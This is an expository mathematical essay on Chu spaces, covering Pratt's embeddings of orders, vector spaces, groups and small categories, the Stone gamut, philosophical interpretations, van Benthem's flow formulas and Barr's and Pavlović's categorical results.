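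For a partially ordered set, let the states be the up-sets, the subsets that contain everything above each of their elements. If a function f between partially ordered sets is monotone, meaning that it preserves the order, then the preimage of every up-set is an up-set. If f is not monotone, there are elements x ≤ y for which f(x) ≤ f(y) is false. The elements greater than or equal to f(x) then form an up-set whose preimage contains x but not y, so the preimage is not an up-set. The Chu maps are therefore exactly the monotone functions. The two-element order q < p has the up-sets ∅, {p} and {p, q}, so its code is the Sierpiński matrix again.

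The same order can have different Chu maps, depending on the choice of states. A chain of three elements has four up-sets, and its 3×4 matrix has ten Chu maps to itself, the ten monotone functions. Removing the column for the empty set leaves the 3×3 matrix that lists the arrows from this chain, as a complete semilattice, to the order 0 < 1. The preimage of {top} then can't be empty, so a monotone function must also send the top element to itself to be a Chu map. Six of the ten do, and they are the functions that preserve greatest lower bounds. Parente uses a different encoding, in which the elements of the order are both the points and the states, and the entry at (a, x) is 1 when a ≤ x. A Chu map is then a pair of functions for which f(a) ≤ y if and only if a ≤ g(y), called an adjoint pair. Of the three monotone functions f from a two-element chain to itself, only the one that sends both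 elements to the top has no such g.

A vector space V with scalars K can be written as a Chu space over K. Its points are the vectors of V, its states are the linear functionals on V, and the entry at v and φ is φ(v). For example, the plane over the field {0, 1}, in which 1 + 1 = 0, has four vectors and four functionals, so its Chu space is a 4 × 4 matrix.

| | 0 | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
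| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(1, 0)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 256 functions from the four vectors to themselves, the Chu maps are the 16 linear ones. In general, if f is linear, it pulls functionals back to functionals. Conversely, suppose that φ∘f is linear for every functional φ on the target. Then every φ sends f(v + w) − f(v) − f(w) to 0. Only the zero vector has this property, so f(v + w) = f(v) + f(w), and the same argument works for scalar multiples. Linearity follows from the matrix here, whereas the definition of maps between Barr's pairs of vector spaces requires it.

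Lafont and Streicher (1991) gave the first embeddings of this kind in *Games semantics for linear logic*. They called a Chu space a game, its points strategies and its states co-strategies, and covered vector spaces, topological spaces and Girard's coherence spaces. A coherence space is a graph. In the Chu space that represents it, the points are the cliques, which are sets of vertices where every two are joined, and the states are the anticliques, where no two are joined. A clique and an anticlique share at most one vertex, so the entry for the pair is the number of vertices they share, which is 0 or 1.

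### Structures with relations

An n-ary relation R on a set A is a set of n-tuples of elements of A. A homomorphism from (A, R) to (B, S) is a function f from A to B such that (f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) belongs to S whenever (a₁, …, aₙ) belongs to R. Graphs and orders are examples with n = 2. In 1993, as de Paiva and Pratt recount, Pratt extended the results of Lafont and Streicher to all such structures. His theorem embeds them fully in Chu(Set, K) for a set K of 2ⁿ elements. The code of (A, R) is as follows:

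- the points are the elements of A;
- the states are the n-tuples (Y₁, …, Yₙ) of subsets of A such that every tuple (a₁, …, aₙ) in R has aᵢ in Yᵢ for at least one i;
- the entry at a and (Y₁, …, Yₙ) is the set of positions i for which a is in Yᵢ.

Each entry is a subset of the n positions, so there are 2ⁿ possible entries. A column determines the subsets Y₁, …, Yₙ, so the encoding is extensional. It remains to show that f is a homomorphism exactly when it pulls every state of (B, S) back to a state of (A, R). Pulling back (Z₁, …, Zₙ) means replacing each Zᵢ by its preimage under f.

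Suppose first that f is a homomorphism, and let (Z₁, …, Zₙ) be a state of (B, S). If (a₁, …, aₙ) is in R, then (f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) is in S, so for some i, f(aᵢ) is in Zᵢ and aᵢ is in the preimage of Zᵢ. The preimages therefore form a state of (A, R).

Now suppose that f is not a homomorphism. Then some tuple (a₁, …, aₙ) in R has an image (f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) outside S. Let Zᵢ be the set of all elements of B except f(aᵢ). The only tuple with no entry in the corresponding Zᵢ is (f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)). This tuple is not in S, so every tuple in S has an entry in the corresponding Zᵢ. Hence (Z₁, …, Zₙ) is a state of (B, S). But no aᵢ is in the preimage of Zᵢ, so the preimages do not form a state of (A, R), and f has no partner g.

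The same device recovers the relation from the code, since a tuple (a₁, …, aₙ) belongs to R exactly when the states do not include the n-tuple of sets whose i-th set leaves out only aᵢ. In *Altavista and Chu spaces*, Pratt (1998) contrasts this with the usual way of presenting a relation, which lists how things associate, as 2, 3 and 5 do in 2 + 3 = 5. The code instead lists the ways they can dissociate.

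The order q < p is a binary relation with three pairs, (q, q), (q, p) and (p, p). Of the 16 pairs (Y₁, Y₂) of subsets of {p, q}, eight meet the condition, so this code is a 2×8 matrix over four values. The up-sets gave a 2×3 matrix over two values with the same three maps to itself. The general method produces a larger matrix over more values because it does not use the fact that the relation is an order.

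A structure with several relations needs one position for each place in each relation. For two relations of arities m and n, we use the tuples of m + n subsets whose first m subsets satisfy the condition for the first relation and whose last n satisfy the condition for the second. The proof is almost the same. If f fails to preserve one relation, we use the sets Zᵢ above for that relation's positions and the whole of B for the others. So K needs 2ᵏ elements, where k is the total arity.

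### Groups

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and inverses. The triples (a, b, ab) form a ternary relation, and a function f preserves it exactly when f(a)f(b) = f(ab), which is the definition of a group homomorphism. Such functions also preserve the identity and inverses. Chu spaces over an eight-element set can therefore encode every group.

For ℤ/2, the relation consists of the four triples (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). All four contain a 0, so ({0}, {0}, {0}) is a state. At this state, the entry for the point 0 is the set of all three positions, and the entry for the point 1 is the empty set. The function that sends both elements to 1 pulls the state back to (∅, ∅, ∅), and the swap pulls it back to ({1}, {1}, {1}). Neither is a state, because neither meets the condition for (0, 0, 0). The only Chu maps from ℤ/2 to itself are therefore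 the identity and the function that sends both elements to 0, which are also the only homomorphisms.

To count the states, let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the complements of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The triple (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) is a state exactly when no element of N₃ is the sum of an element of N₁ and an element of N₂.

| N₁ and N₂ | pairs (N₁, N₂) | choices of N₃ for each | states |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one empty | 7 | 4 | 28 |
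| one element each | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| neither empty, at least one with two elements | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The code of a two-element group is a 2×41 matrix, with 41 states. The code of the Klein four-group, which consists of pairs of elements of ℤ/2, has 1,045 states.

Topologies can be included in the same way. A state of a topological group consists of a state of the underlying group and an open set. The open set adds a fourth position, so the Chu space is over a set of 16 values. The Chu maps are the continuous homomorphisms.

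### Any small category

A category is small if its arrows form a set. Pratt's second theorem, from 1996, is that every small category C embeds fully in Chu(Set, K), where K is the set of all arrows of C, even if the objects of C have no elements. The Chu space representing an object c has the arrows into c as its points and the arrows out of c as its states. Its entry at point p and state s is the composite s∘p, which applies p first.

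An arrow m from c to d gives a Chu map between the codes. It sends a point p forward to m∘p and a state s of d back to s∘m. The adjointness condition is

s∘(m∘p) = (s∘m)∘p,

which is associativity. Different arrows give different Chu maps, because the forward function sends the identity 1_c to m.

To show that there are no other Chu maps, let (f, g) be any Chu map from the code of c to the code of d. The adjointness condition at the point 1_c and the state 1_d gives

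1_d∘f(1_c) = g(1_d)∘1_c,

so f(1_c) = g(1_d). Let m be this arrow. It ends at d because it is a point of d's code, and it starts at c because it is a state of c's code. For any point p, the condition at p and 1_d gives f(p) = g(1_d)∘p = m∘p. For any state s, the condition at 1_c and s gives g(s) = s∘f(1_c) = s∘m. The Chu map is therefore the one that comes from m.

For example, let C have two objects c and d and one arrow m from c to d besides the identities. K then has three elements. The code of c has the single row 1_c, m, and the code of d has the single column m, 1_d. A Chu map from the code of c to the code of d must match an entry of the row with an equal entry of the column. Only m occurs in both, so there is exactly one such map. There is no Chu map in the other direction, because it would have to match the entry 1_c in the code of c with an equal entry in the code of d, where 1_c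 does not occur.

A group can be treated as a category with one object, where the arrows are the group's elements and composition is multiplication. The code of that object is the group's multiplication table. For ℤ/2 the table has rows 0, 1 and 1, 0, which is E with its columns exchanged. The two Chu maps from E to itself, the identity and the swap, correspond to the two elements of the group. This code represents a single group with its elements as arrows, whereas the 2×41 matrix represents ℤ/2 as one object among all groups.

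The first theorem embeds the category of all groups over eight values, but the second doesn't apply to it because the category isn't small. The second theorem applies to small categories even when their objects are not sets with relations, but its value set grows with the category. Its encoding also isn't a realization, because the points of each Chu space are arrows even when the original object has elements of its own.

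Pratt stated a version that keeps the underlying sets unchanged. It embeds any small category whose objects are sets with structure and whose arrows are functions, taking K to be the disjoint union of those sets. When none of the sets is empty, the states for an object c can be the arrows out of c, with entry s(x) at x and s. For a Chu morphism (f, g) from c to d, the condition at the state 1_d gives f(x) = h(x), where h = g(1_d), so f is an arrow of the category.

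### The Stone gamut

*The Stone Gamut* (Pratt, 1995) arranges these structures on a chart with two axes, the shape of the matrix and the size of K. The name refers to Marshall Stone, who matched Boolean algebras with certain topological spaces. Pratt chose "gamut" because "spectrum" already had a meaning in Stone's theory.

The horizontal axis runs from −1 to 1 and measures what Pratt calls coherence. Sets are at −1 because their matrices have every possible column. The transposes of these matrices are at 1 because they have every possible row, and they encode complete atomic Boolean algebras. Each such algebra consists of all subsets of a set, with union, intersection and complement as its operations.

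For a finite matrix over {0, 1} with r different rows and c different columns, nLab's *Stone gamut* gives Pratt's formula:

(P − Q)/(P + Q), where P = 2ʳ − c and Q = 2ᶜ − r.

P is the number of columns missing from the matrix, and Q is the number of missing rows. Transposing the matrix swaps P and Q, which changes the sign. The matrices above have the following positions.

| structure | shape | coherence |
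|---|---|---|
| two-element set | 2×4 | −1 |
| Sierpiński space | 2×3 | −5/7 |
| three-element chain, monotone functions | 3×4 | −9/17 |
| three-element chain as a complete semilattice | 3×3 | 0 |
| plane over the field {0, 1} | 4×4 | 0 |
| subsets of a two-element set as a Boolean algebra | 4×2 | 1 |

Pratt noticed that 0 is the only coherence value from −1/3 to 1/3 that occurs. The matrix of a ten-element chain is almost square, at 10×11, but its coherence is about −0.336. Adding one column to a large square matrix roughly doubles Q, which grows exponentially with the number of columns, but hardly changes P.

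In *Golden Age/FOM plans* (Pratt, 1997), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Pratt assigns coherence 0 to finite abelian groups, finite-dimensional vector spaces and complete semilattices. He assigns the same value to locally compact abelian groups and topological vector spaces, the self-dual structures that Barr began with. Pratt also interpreted this balance between points and states philosophically, with points as body and states as mind.

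The chart's vertical axis is the size of K. If K is empty, the matrix can have no entries, so the set of points or the set of states must be empty, and the Chu space is a plain set or the transpose of one. If K has one element, a Chu space is a pair of sets. When K has two elements, the chart includes orders, topologies and the structures of Stone duality. By 16 elements, it also includes groups, rings, fields, graphs and categories.

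A ring's addition and multiplication would together need six positions and 64 values if each had its own ternary relation. But the tuples (a, b, a + b, ab) record both operations in one relation with four positions, which needs only 16 values, provided that homomorphisms have to preserve only addition and multiplication. If a structure has several sorts of element, such as vectors and scalars, it needs additional positions to mark the sorts.

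Manzouri restates a theorem about the size of the value set. Assuming the generalized continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, Chu(Set, K) has a realization in Chu(Set, K′) exactly when K has at most as many elements as K′. So if K′ is larger than K, Chu(Set, K′) has no realization in Chu(Set, K).

Pratt points out that relational structures make up only a small part of the Chu spaces at their level. With four values and two points, there are 16 possible columns and so 65,536 possible sets of columns. Only 16 of these sets encode a binary relation, because a two-element set has 16 binary relations.

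### What the embeddings lose

A full embedding preserves the maps between the embedded objects, but it need not preserve products, sums or other constructions. The product of two groups is defined by the maps into it from all groups, while the product of their codes is defined by the maps into it from all Chu spaces, most of which don't encode groups. The two products can therefore differ. For example, the product of two copies of the code of ℤ/2 has 4 points and 41 + 41 = 82 states, while the code of the product group, the Klein four-group, has 1,045 states.

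Coding topological spaces as Chu spaces preserves some constructions, such as disjoint unions, but not others, such as products. An open set of a disjoint union consists of an open set from each space, so the sum of two codes is the code of the disjoint union. The product of the Sierpiński code with itself has six states, but ∅ and the whole set each occur twice, so only four columns are different. The product space has six open sets, and one of the two missing from the product of the codes is {(p, p)}, the intersection of two sets that are present.

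The tensor of the Sierpiński code with itself has the six open sets of the product space as its states, but for the real line, the tensor also has states that are not open in the plane. Its states are the subsets of the plane whose horizontal and vertical slices are all open. One such subset is the plane with the points (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3), … removed. Each slice loses at most one point, so it remains open. The subset is not open in the plane, because it contains (0, 0) and the removed points converge to (0, 0). The code that gives a set all its subsets as states turns products of sets into tensors. It does not preserve the internal hom, as de Paiva and Pratt note for the corresponding embedding of any V.

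Whether transposition gives the natural dual of a structure depends on the code. For a finite-dimensional vector space, it exchanges vectors with functionals, giving the code of the dual space. For a coherence space, it exchanges cliques with anticliques, giving Girard's dual, the graph in which joined and unjoined pairs are swapped. According to nLab, many dualities between different categories are also restrictions of transposition. But transposition does not give the dual of the abelian group ℤ/2, which is ℤ/2 itself. The transpose of its 2×41 matrix has 41 points and two states, and it is not the code of any group, because a group with 41 elements would need far more than two states.

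The group ℤ/2 has a shorter code because it is also the one-dimensional vector space over {0, 1}. Its code as a vector space is a 2×2 matrix over two values. This matrix has the same two maps to itself as the group does, and its transpose is the code of the dual space. The shorter code relies on the fact that functionals distinguish vectors. The longer code works for any ternary relation, and the proof that it works uses neither associativity nor inverses, so it can't by itself yield anything specific to groups.

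Every small category embeds in the category of graphs, as well as in Chu spaces. Pultr and Trnková's 1980 monograph covers the results for graphs. Since graphs embed in Chu(Set, K) when K has four elements, every small category does too, though this embedding may not keep the elements of the category's objects. Pratt claims more for Chu spaces, that they can keep those elements for any small category of sets with structure. He considers this well beyond any other existing notion of structure.

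## What does it mean to say that points and states are dual?

The codes for groups and topological spaces start with a set of points and use the states to describe its structure, but Pratt does not think that points have this priority. In a 1995 conference paper, *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics*, he starts from two categories of equal standing, Set and Setᵒᵖ, and treats the matrix of a Chu space as the interaction between them. He compares the two categories to the numbers 1 and −1. Transposition exchanges the categories as negation exchanges the numbers, and the other Chu spaces lie between the categories as an interval of other numbers lies between −1 and 1.

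### Sets and Boolean algebras

A Boolean algebra is a partially ordered set with a least element 0 and a greatest element 1. Any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, these two operations distribute over each other, and every element has a complement. The algebra is complete if every subset has both bounds. It is atomic if every non-zero element is at or above an atom, which is a non-zero element with only 0 below it.

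The complete atomic Boolean algebras in the Stone gamut are, up to isomorphism, the algebras of all subsets of a set, because the atoms below an element determine it. The atoms correspond to the one-element subsets.

Transposing the code of a set A over {0, 1} turns the subsets of A from states into points. A Chu map from the transposed code of A to that of B consists of a function F from subsets of A to subsets of B and a function g from B to A such that

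b is in F(U) if and only if g(b) is in U.

So F(U) is the preimage of U under g, and preimages preserve unions, intersections and complements. Conversely, suppose that F preserves all unions and complements. The one-element subsets of A are disjoint and have union A, so their images are disjoint and have union B. Each b then lies in F({a}) for exactly one a, and we set g(b) = a. Since U is the union of its one-element subsets, b is in F(U) exactly when g(b) is in U. The Chu maps between transposed codes are therefore the homomorphisms of complete atomic Boolean algebras. For a two-element set, four of the 256 functions from the four subsets to themselves are homomorphisms, one for each function g from the set to itself.

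The same exchange turns finite partial orders into finite distributive lattices. For example, the order q < p has three up-sets, which form a chain. There are three monotone functions from the order to itself, and three from the chain to itself that fix its top and bottom, one for each place the middle element can go.

Pratt distinguishes the points of a Chu space from its states by how they transform. A function f from the points of A to those of B can identify points by sending them to the same point, and it can adjoin new ones, the points of B outside its image. The backward function g sends states of B to states of A. Seen as a way to turn the states of A into those of B, it copies a state of A when several states of B map to it and deletes one when none do. The map from the table of animals to the table of birds and mammals identifies the bat with the platypus and deletes "flies" and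 "lays eggs".

### Events of a process

De Paiva and Pratt recount that in 1992 Vineet Gupta and Pratt used Chu spaces to model processes. The points are events, and each state is the set of events that have happened so far. To make tea, for example, one boils water and warms the pot, in either order, and then pours.

| | start | boiled | warmed | ready | poured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **boil** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
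| **warm** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **pour** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Boiling precedes pouring, because "boil" has a 1 in every state where "pour" does. The process can go from state x to state y if every event that has happened in x has also happened in y. It can go from "boiled" to "ready" but not to "warmed", because that would undo the boiling. Comparing rows gives the order of events, and comparing columns gives the possible transitions. Pratt calls both calculations residuation.

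His standard example of a tensor product is a railway timetable, where each point is the arrival of one train at one station. The points form a grid in which each row lists one train's arrivals and each column lists the arrivals at one station. With two trains and two stations, each pair in a fixed order, the tensor product has six states.

### Body and mind

Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact in the pineal gland. Critics objected that such dissimilar things could not interact. Some later philosophers said that God makes them appear to interact, and others rejected one of the two substances. Pratt keeps both and denies that their interaction is the hard case to explain.

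He first assigns sets to body and the objects of Setᵒᵖ to mind. He regards it as physical when mathematicians identify and adjoin points in spaces and groups, and as mental when logicians and programmers copy and delete in proofs and spreadsheets. He also argues algebraically that a bare set has no mental side, because it has no operations and satisfies no equations beyond x = x. By contrast, a complete atomic Boolean algebra has every operation that its homomorphisms could respect, and any new equation would collapse it to a single element.

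In a general Chu space, the body consists of events and the mind of states. An entry of 1 at event a and state x can be read forward in time, as a having left an impression on x, or backward, as a mind in state x inferring that a has happened. Pratt allows no other direct interaction. Events interact with each other only through states, and states only through events. For example, a precedes b when a has happened in every state where b has. Descartes's successors took the action of bodies on bodies for granted and tried to explain from there how body and mind interact. Pratt instead takes the interaction of body and mind as basic and derives interactions between events and between states from it.

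Any matrix over {0, 1} yields an order on its events and a transition relation on its states, so neither needs a separate postulate. The matrix also distinguishes conflict from independence, which the order alone does not. If two events a and b conflict, so that either can happen but not both, the states are ∅, {a} and {b}. If they are independent, there is a fourth state, {a, b}. The order is the same in both cases, because neither event precedes the other.

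But Descartes's critics asked how an event in the body could affect a mind, and the argument only assumes that it does, by setting an entry of the matrix to 1. The matrix also need not come first mathematically. In the tea example, the order of events determines the states, which are the sets of events that contain everything that must come before their members. One could therefore start from the interaction of bodies and derive the matrix.

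The labels "body" and "mind" also come from outside the mathematics. The 2×2 identity matrix is its own transpose, so nothing in it shows which side is the mind. Pratt argues for the labels by analogy with the work of mathematicians and programmers. He accepts that even a pet rock has a mind in his sense, so the theory does not explain what distinguishes things that think.

### Tokens and types

Barwise and Seligman, in *Information Flow* (1997), ask how one thing can carry information about another. Their classifications are Chu spaces over {0, 1}. The points are tokens, such as a particular light bulb at a particular time, and the states are types, such as "lit" and "live". One type entails another if every token of the first is also a token of the second, as "lit" entails "live". Pratt compares columns in the same way to get the transitions of a process. In the table of animals, "has feathers"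 entails both "flies" and "lays eggs".

Their maps, called infomorphisms, send types forward and tokens backward, so an infomorphism from A to B is a Chu map from B to A. A simplified version of one of their examples relates punctuation to sentences. The infomorphism sends each written sentence to its final mark, the type "question mark" to "question", and the type "full stop" to "statement". The adjointness condition requires a sentence to end in a question mark exactly when it is a question.

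Barwise and Seligman model a system with several parts using a classification of the whole system and an infomorphism into it from each part. A token of the whole, such as an entire flashlight, connects a particular switch to a particular bulb. If "the switch is on" entails "the bulb is lit" among whole flashlights, the state of the switch carries information about the bulb. They insist on tokens because particular things carry information. They criticise Fred Dretske's earlier theory for using conditional probabilities of events, because such events are really types.

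De Paiva and Pratt say the rediscovery was independent, but Barwise and Seligman knew of the connection by the time of publication. A footnote traces the structure back to Garrett Birkhoff's "polarities" of 1940 and mentions the name "Chu spaces".

Barwise and Seligman also transpose their matrices, but they let the inquiry determine which things are tokens and which are types, rather than treating the two as different substances. Types are usually the things we already know about, and tokens are the things we want to find out about. For example, we can use sentences to classify the mathematical structures in which they are true, or use the structures to classify the sentences.

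### Preparations and tests

In physics, the two sides can be the ways to prepare a system and the yes/no tests on it. Abramsky proved that his matrices of probabilities represent the symmetries of quantum systems exactly, and that three values, "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "maybe", are enough for this. Buffenoir (2025), in *The logic of quantum mechanics*, tries to build quantum logic from three such values.

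Buffenoir treats two preparations as the same physical state if every test gives the same result on both, and two tests as the same effect if they give the same result on every preparation. This merges equal rows and equal columns of the Chu space, whose points are the physical states and whose states are the effects. Randomly mixing several preparations gives a physical state on which a test has a definite result only if it has that result on every preparation in the mixture.

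For example, suppose a system has two fully determined states, "up" and "down", and their mixture. An effect can take any of the three values at "up" and any at "down", so there are nine effects. Its value at the mixture is the common value if the two agree, and "maybe" if they differ. The Chu maps from this space to itself are the functions on physical states that respect mixtures. Nine of the 27 functions do, because the images of "up" and "down" determine the image of the mixture.

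Buffenoir defines effects in terms of physical states, but he also proves that an assignment of values to the effects comes from exactly one physical state if it respects mixtures and the exchange of yes and no, and gives "yes" to the test that always succeeds. States and effects therefore determine each other.

Three-valued matrices can also describe classical systems, and nothing in the example above is specifically quantum. The quantum features come from how Buffenoir treats composite systems, which had long been the weak point of quantum logic. Earlier ways of combining the logics of two systems left out entangled states. Buffenoir starts by requiring a tensor product and an involution on states. The resulting models allow Bell non-locality, where distant measurements are correlated in ways that locally fixed outcomes could not explain. In these models, no process can broadcast an arbitrary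 state to two systems.

### Which statements pass along a Chu map?

If (f, g) is a Chu map from A to B, some statements that are true of A must also be true of B. Johan van Benthem determined which ones for first-order statements about Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Such statements combine claims about single entries by "and", "or" and "not", and they can quantify over points and over states. In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (van Benthem, 2000), a flow formula is a statement built from

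- r(a, x) = 1 and r(a, x) = 0,
- "and" and "or",
- "for some point" and "for every state".

If there is a Chu map (f, g) from A to B, every flow formula true in A is also true in B. Suppose A has a point a such that φ(a, x) holds for every state x, where φ combines claims about entries in the row of a. Let y be any state of B. Then g(y) is a state of A, so φ(a, g(y)) holds. By the adjointness condition, s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)), so φ(f(a), y) also holds. Therefore f(a) has the same property in B.

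The general proof repeats these steps for each quantifier, in whatever order they occur. If particular points and states appear in a flow formula, f maps the points forward and g maps the states backward.

In the table of animals, the robin has a 1 in every column, so its image, "bird", must have a 1 in every column of the coarser table, and it does. No Chu map goes from the table of animals to the identity matrix, because the identity matrix has no row of ones. The statement "every point has a 1 in some column" is true of the animals but false of the coarser table, where "mammal" has only a 0. This statement isn't a flow formula, because "every" applies to points and "some" to states.

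Flow formulas use "some" for points and "every" for states, but De Paiva and Pratt describe them with these quantifiers reversed. Statements in the reversed form pass backward along a Chu map from A to B. So the order of events passes forward along the map, while entailments between types pass backward. Barwise and Seligman take this backward direction as the direction of the infomorphism.

Flow formulas also explain why the following matrix, due to Pratt, has no Chu map to itself except the identity.

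| | x | y | z | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One row contains another if it has a 1 wherever the other does. Only row 1 contains two rows that share no 1, namely rows 3 and 4. Only row 2 has a 1 in every column where row 1 has a 0. Only row 4 is contained in both row 1 and row 2, and only row 3 has a 0 wherever rows 1 and 2 both have a 1. These descriptions are all flow formulas, so f must send each point to itself. The columns are all different, so g is also the identity.

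Van Benthem proved the converse, that a first-order statement that passes forward along every Chu map is equivalent to a flow formula. The main idea of the proof is easiest to see for finite spaces, where he shows that there is a Chu map from A to B if every flow formula true of A is true of B. He chooses f(a) to be a point of B that satisfies every flow formula true of a. Such a point exists because otherwise each point b of B would fail some formula that a satisfies, and "some point satisfies all these formulas" would be a flow formula true of A and false of B, contradicting the assumption. He chooses the other values of f and g one at a time in the same way. For infinite spaces, he first enlarges the spaces so that such choices always exist.

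Feferman's *Ah, Chu!* (1999) strengthened the theorem. He considered only the Chu maps where every point of A is also a point of B, every state of B is also a state of A, and f and g send each element to itself. Such maps adjoin points and delete states without identifying or copying any. Feferman used a general theorem of logic to show that any first-order statement preserved by these maps is equivalent to a flow formula, and is therefore preserved by all Chu maps. So of the four operations Pratt distinguished, only adjoining and deleting restrict which first-order statements are preserved.

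Feferman's version allows equations between points and between states. Parente notes that "a = a′" passes forward but "a ≠ a′" need not, because f may send both points to the same point. For states, inequality passes forward but equality need not. Parente also characterises the statements preserved by dense Chu maps. A Chu map is dense if every column of B that contains a 1 has a 1 at some point in the image of f. Dense maps also preserve the statement that a column is all zeros.

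### Are sets of points enough?

In all these readings, points and states form two sets. A locale, the basic object of point-free topology, has a lattice of open sets but may not have enough points to tell them apart. For example, the regular open subsets of the real line, those that equal the interior of their closure, form a complete Boolean algebra. This algebra has no atoms, because every non-empty regular open set contains a smaller non-empty one. Each point would have to correspond to an atom, so this locale has no points. If a Chu space has these open sets as states and no points, all its columns are empty, and merging equal columns leaves one state.

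Vickers (2022), in *Generalized point-free spaces, pointwise*, reasons about locales with generalised points, which can belong to a topos other than Set. A topos is a category enough like Set to do mathematics in. In a January 2023 email exchange, Pratt asked him whether Chu(Set, {0, 1}) was the right setting for topology, or whether a suitable topos should replace Set. Vickers (2023), in *Terminology for point-free topology?*, replied that replacing Set would not help, because insisting on a set of points "smashes too much topological structure".

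His argument concerns bundles, which are families of spaces that vary over a base space. In the topos of sheaves over the base, a bundle is a single space. Its set of points in that topos consists of local sections, which are continuous choices of one point above each point of an open subset of the base. For example, a bundle over the Sierpiński space could have one point above q and none above p. The only open set that contains q also contains p, so no local section can include the point above q. The bundle therefore has an empty set of points in the topos, even though the bundle itself is not empty.

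Vickers prefers a single generic point. He compares it to the formal parameter of a computer procedure, which can take any suitable value. The generic point belongs to a topos constructed for it, and substituting particular values for it gives the other points. It is enough for most purposes, so pairing it with a set of states would add nothing.

In a reply of 23 January 2023, Pratt suggested that a dense set of points, "suitably defined", might be enough to represent a locale. His example was the points of ordinary space whose coordinates are fractions with a power of 2 in the denominator. Density in the usual sense is not enough, because the real line and the real line without √2 contain the same fractions of this kind, so their columns would be equal. Pratt conceded that if generic points had to replace concrete ones, he no longer saw how any Chu space could represent a locale.

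## Is the construction canonical, and what does it fail to preserve?

Barr found the tensor product of Chu spaces by guessing half of it and solving for the rest. In *Chu I*, Pavlović (1993) recalls that the construction "looked a bit mysterious and ad hoc" when it first appeared. Barr later derived it from ordinary algebra, and Pavlović characterised the resulting category by the functors into it.

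### Chu spaces as modules

Barr's derivation starts from V × Vᵒᵖ, the category of pairs (A, X) with no further data, which is the same as Chu(V, 1). The obvious tensor of (A, X) and (B, Y) is (A ⊗ B, X ⊗ Y), but it usually has no internal hom. A tensor with an internal hom distributes over sums, and the sum of (B, Y) and (C, Z) is (B + C, Y × Z). For sets, the obvious tensor would therefore need X × (Y × Z) to be isomorphic to (X × Y) × (X × Z). If X, Y and Z each have two elements, the first product has 8 elements and the second has 16.

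Barr instead solves for the tensor as he did for vector spaces, which gives

(A, X) ⊗ (B, Y) = (A ⊗ B, (A ⊸ Y) × (B ⊸ X)).

A map from this tensor to the dual of a third pair (C, Z) consists of the same three arrows as in the proof that Chu(V, k) is star-autonomous, except that here they don't have to agree. The same proof therefore shows that V × Vᵒᵖ is star-autonomous. Its unit is (I, 1), where 1 is the terminal object of V, and its dualizing object is (1, I).

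The next step is to find scalars. A monoid in a category with a tensor is an object M with an associative multiplication M ⊗ M → M and a unit for it; a ring is a monoid in the category of abelian groups. Every object k of V gives a monoid (I, k) in V × Vᵒᵖ. By the formula above, (I, k) ⊗ (I, k) is isomorphic to (I, k × k). Arrows in the second component are reversed, so the multiplication requires an arrow from k to k × k, and the diagonal, which copies its input, provides it. The unit requires an arrow from k to 1, and there is exactly one.

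The monoid laws follow from properties of copying. The unit laws hold because making a copy and discarding it changes nothing. The multiplication is associative because copying either of two copies gives the same three copies, and it is commutative because swapping two copies has no effect. The object k needs no structure of its own.

An action of (I, k) on (A, X) amounts to a pairing of A and X. For sets, the backward half of the action sends each state x to x together with its column. Acting twice produces the same column twice, so the associative law for actions always holds. A map (f, g) from (A, X) to (B, Y) respects the actions when two functions on Y are equal. One sends y to g(y) and the column of A at g(y). The other sends y to g(y) and the column of B at y, pulled back along f. They are equal exactly when

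r(a, g(y)) = s(f(a), y) for all a and y,

which is the adjointness condition. So both the pairing and the condition on maps follow from the choice of scalars.

The modules over a commutative ring have a tensor product and an internal hom. Barr uses a similar fact about a commutative monoid M in a star-autonomous category. The modules over M, meaning the objects on which M acts, also form a star-autonomous category, with unit M and dualizing object M*. For M = (I, k), these are (I, k) and (k, I), the unit and dualizing object of Chu(V, k).

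This derivation requires V to have a terminal object, which Chu's theorem does not. For example, if V is the real numbers in their usual order, with addition as the tensor, then V has pullbacks but no largest element, and so no terminal object. V × Vᵒᵖ therefore has no tensor unit, but Chu(V, k) still exists, and its objects are the pairs (p, q) with p + q ≤ k.

Barr discovered the derivation while studying tensor products that don't commute, the case where it saves the most work. His earlier construction for that case used sequences of objects, infinite in both directions, with a pairing between each object and the next. The derivation gives the same category using objects on which the scalars act from both sides, with far less calculation.

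### Functors into Chu(V, k)

A free construction has a simple description of the maps out of it. For example, a homomorphism from the free group on a set X to a group G amounts to a function from X to G. A cofree construction has a simple description of the maps into it. Pavlović proved that Chu(V, k) is cofree: for every star-autonomous category D,

functors from D to Chu(V, k) that preserve duality correspond to functors from D to V.

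The functors F from D to V must come with arrows

F(A) ⊗ F(B) → F(A ⊗ B), I → F(I) and F(⊥) → k

that satisfy coherence equations. These arrows need not be isomorphisms, so F preserves the structure only in a weak sense, which category theorists call lax. Functors from D to Chu(V, k) need the first two kinds of arrow and must also preserve duals up to isomorphism. Given F, the corresponding functor sends A to the Chu object with points F(A), states F(A*) and the pairing

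F(A) ⊗ F(A*) → F(A ⊗ A*) → F(⊥) → k.

F supplies the points directly, and its value at the dual of A supplies the states.

For example, let D have one object and one arrow, and let V be Set. Then F picks out a set M with a commutative, associative multiplication and a unit, along with a function ε from M to K. The corresponding Chu space has M as both its points and its states, and its entry at a and b is ε(ab). If M is {0, 1} with addition modulo 2 as its multiplication, and ε is the identity, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

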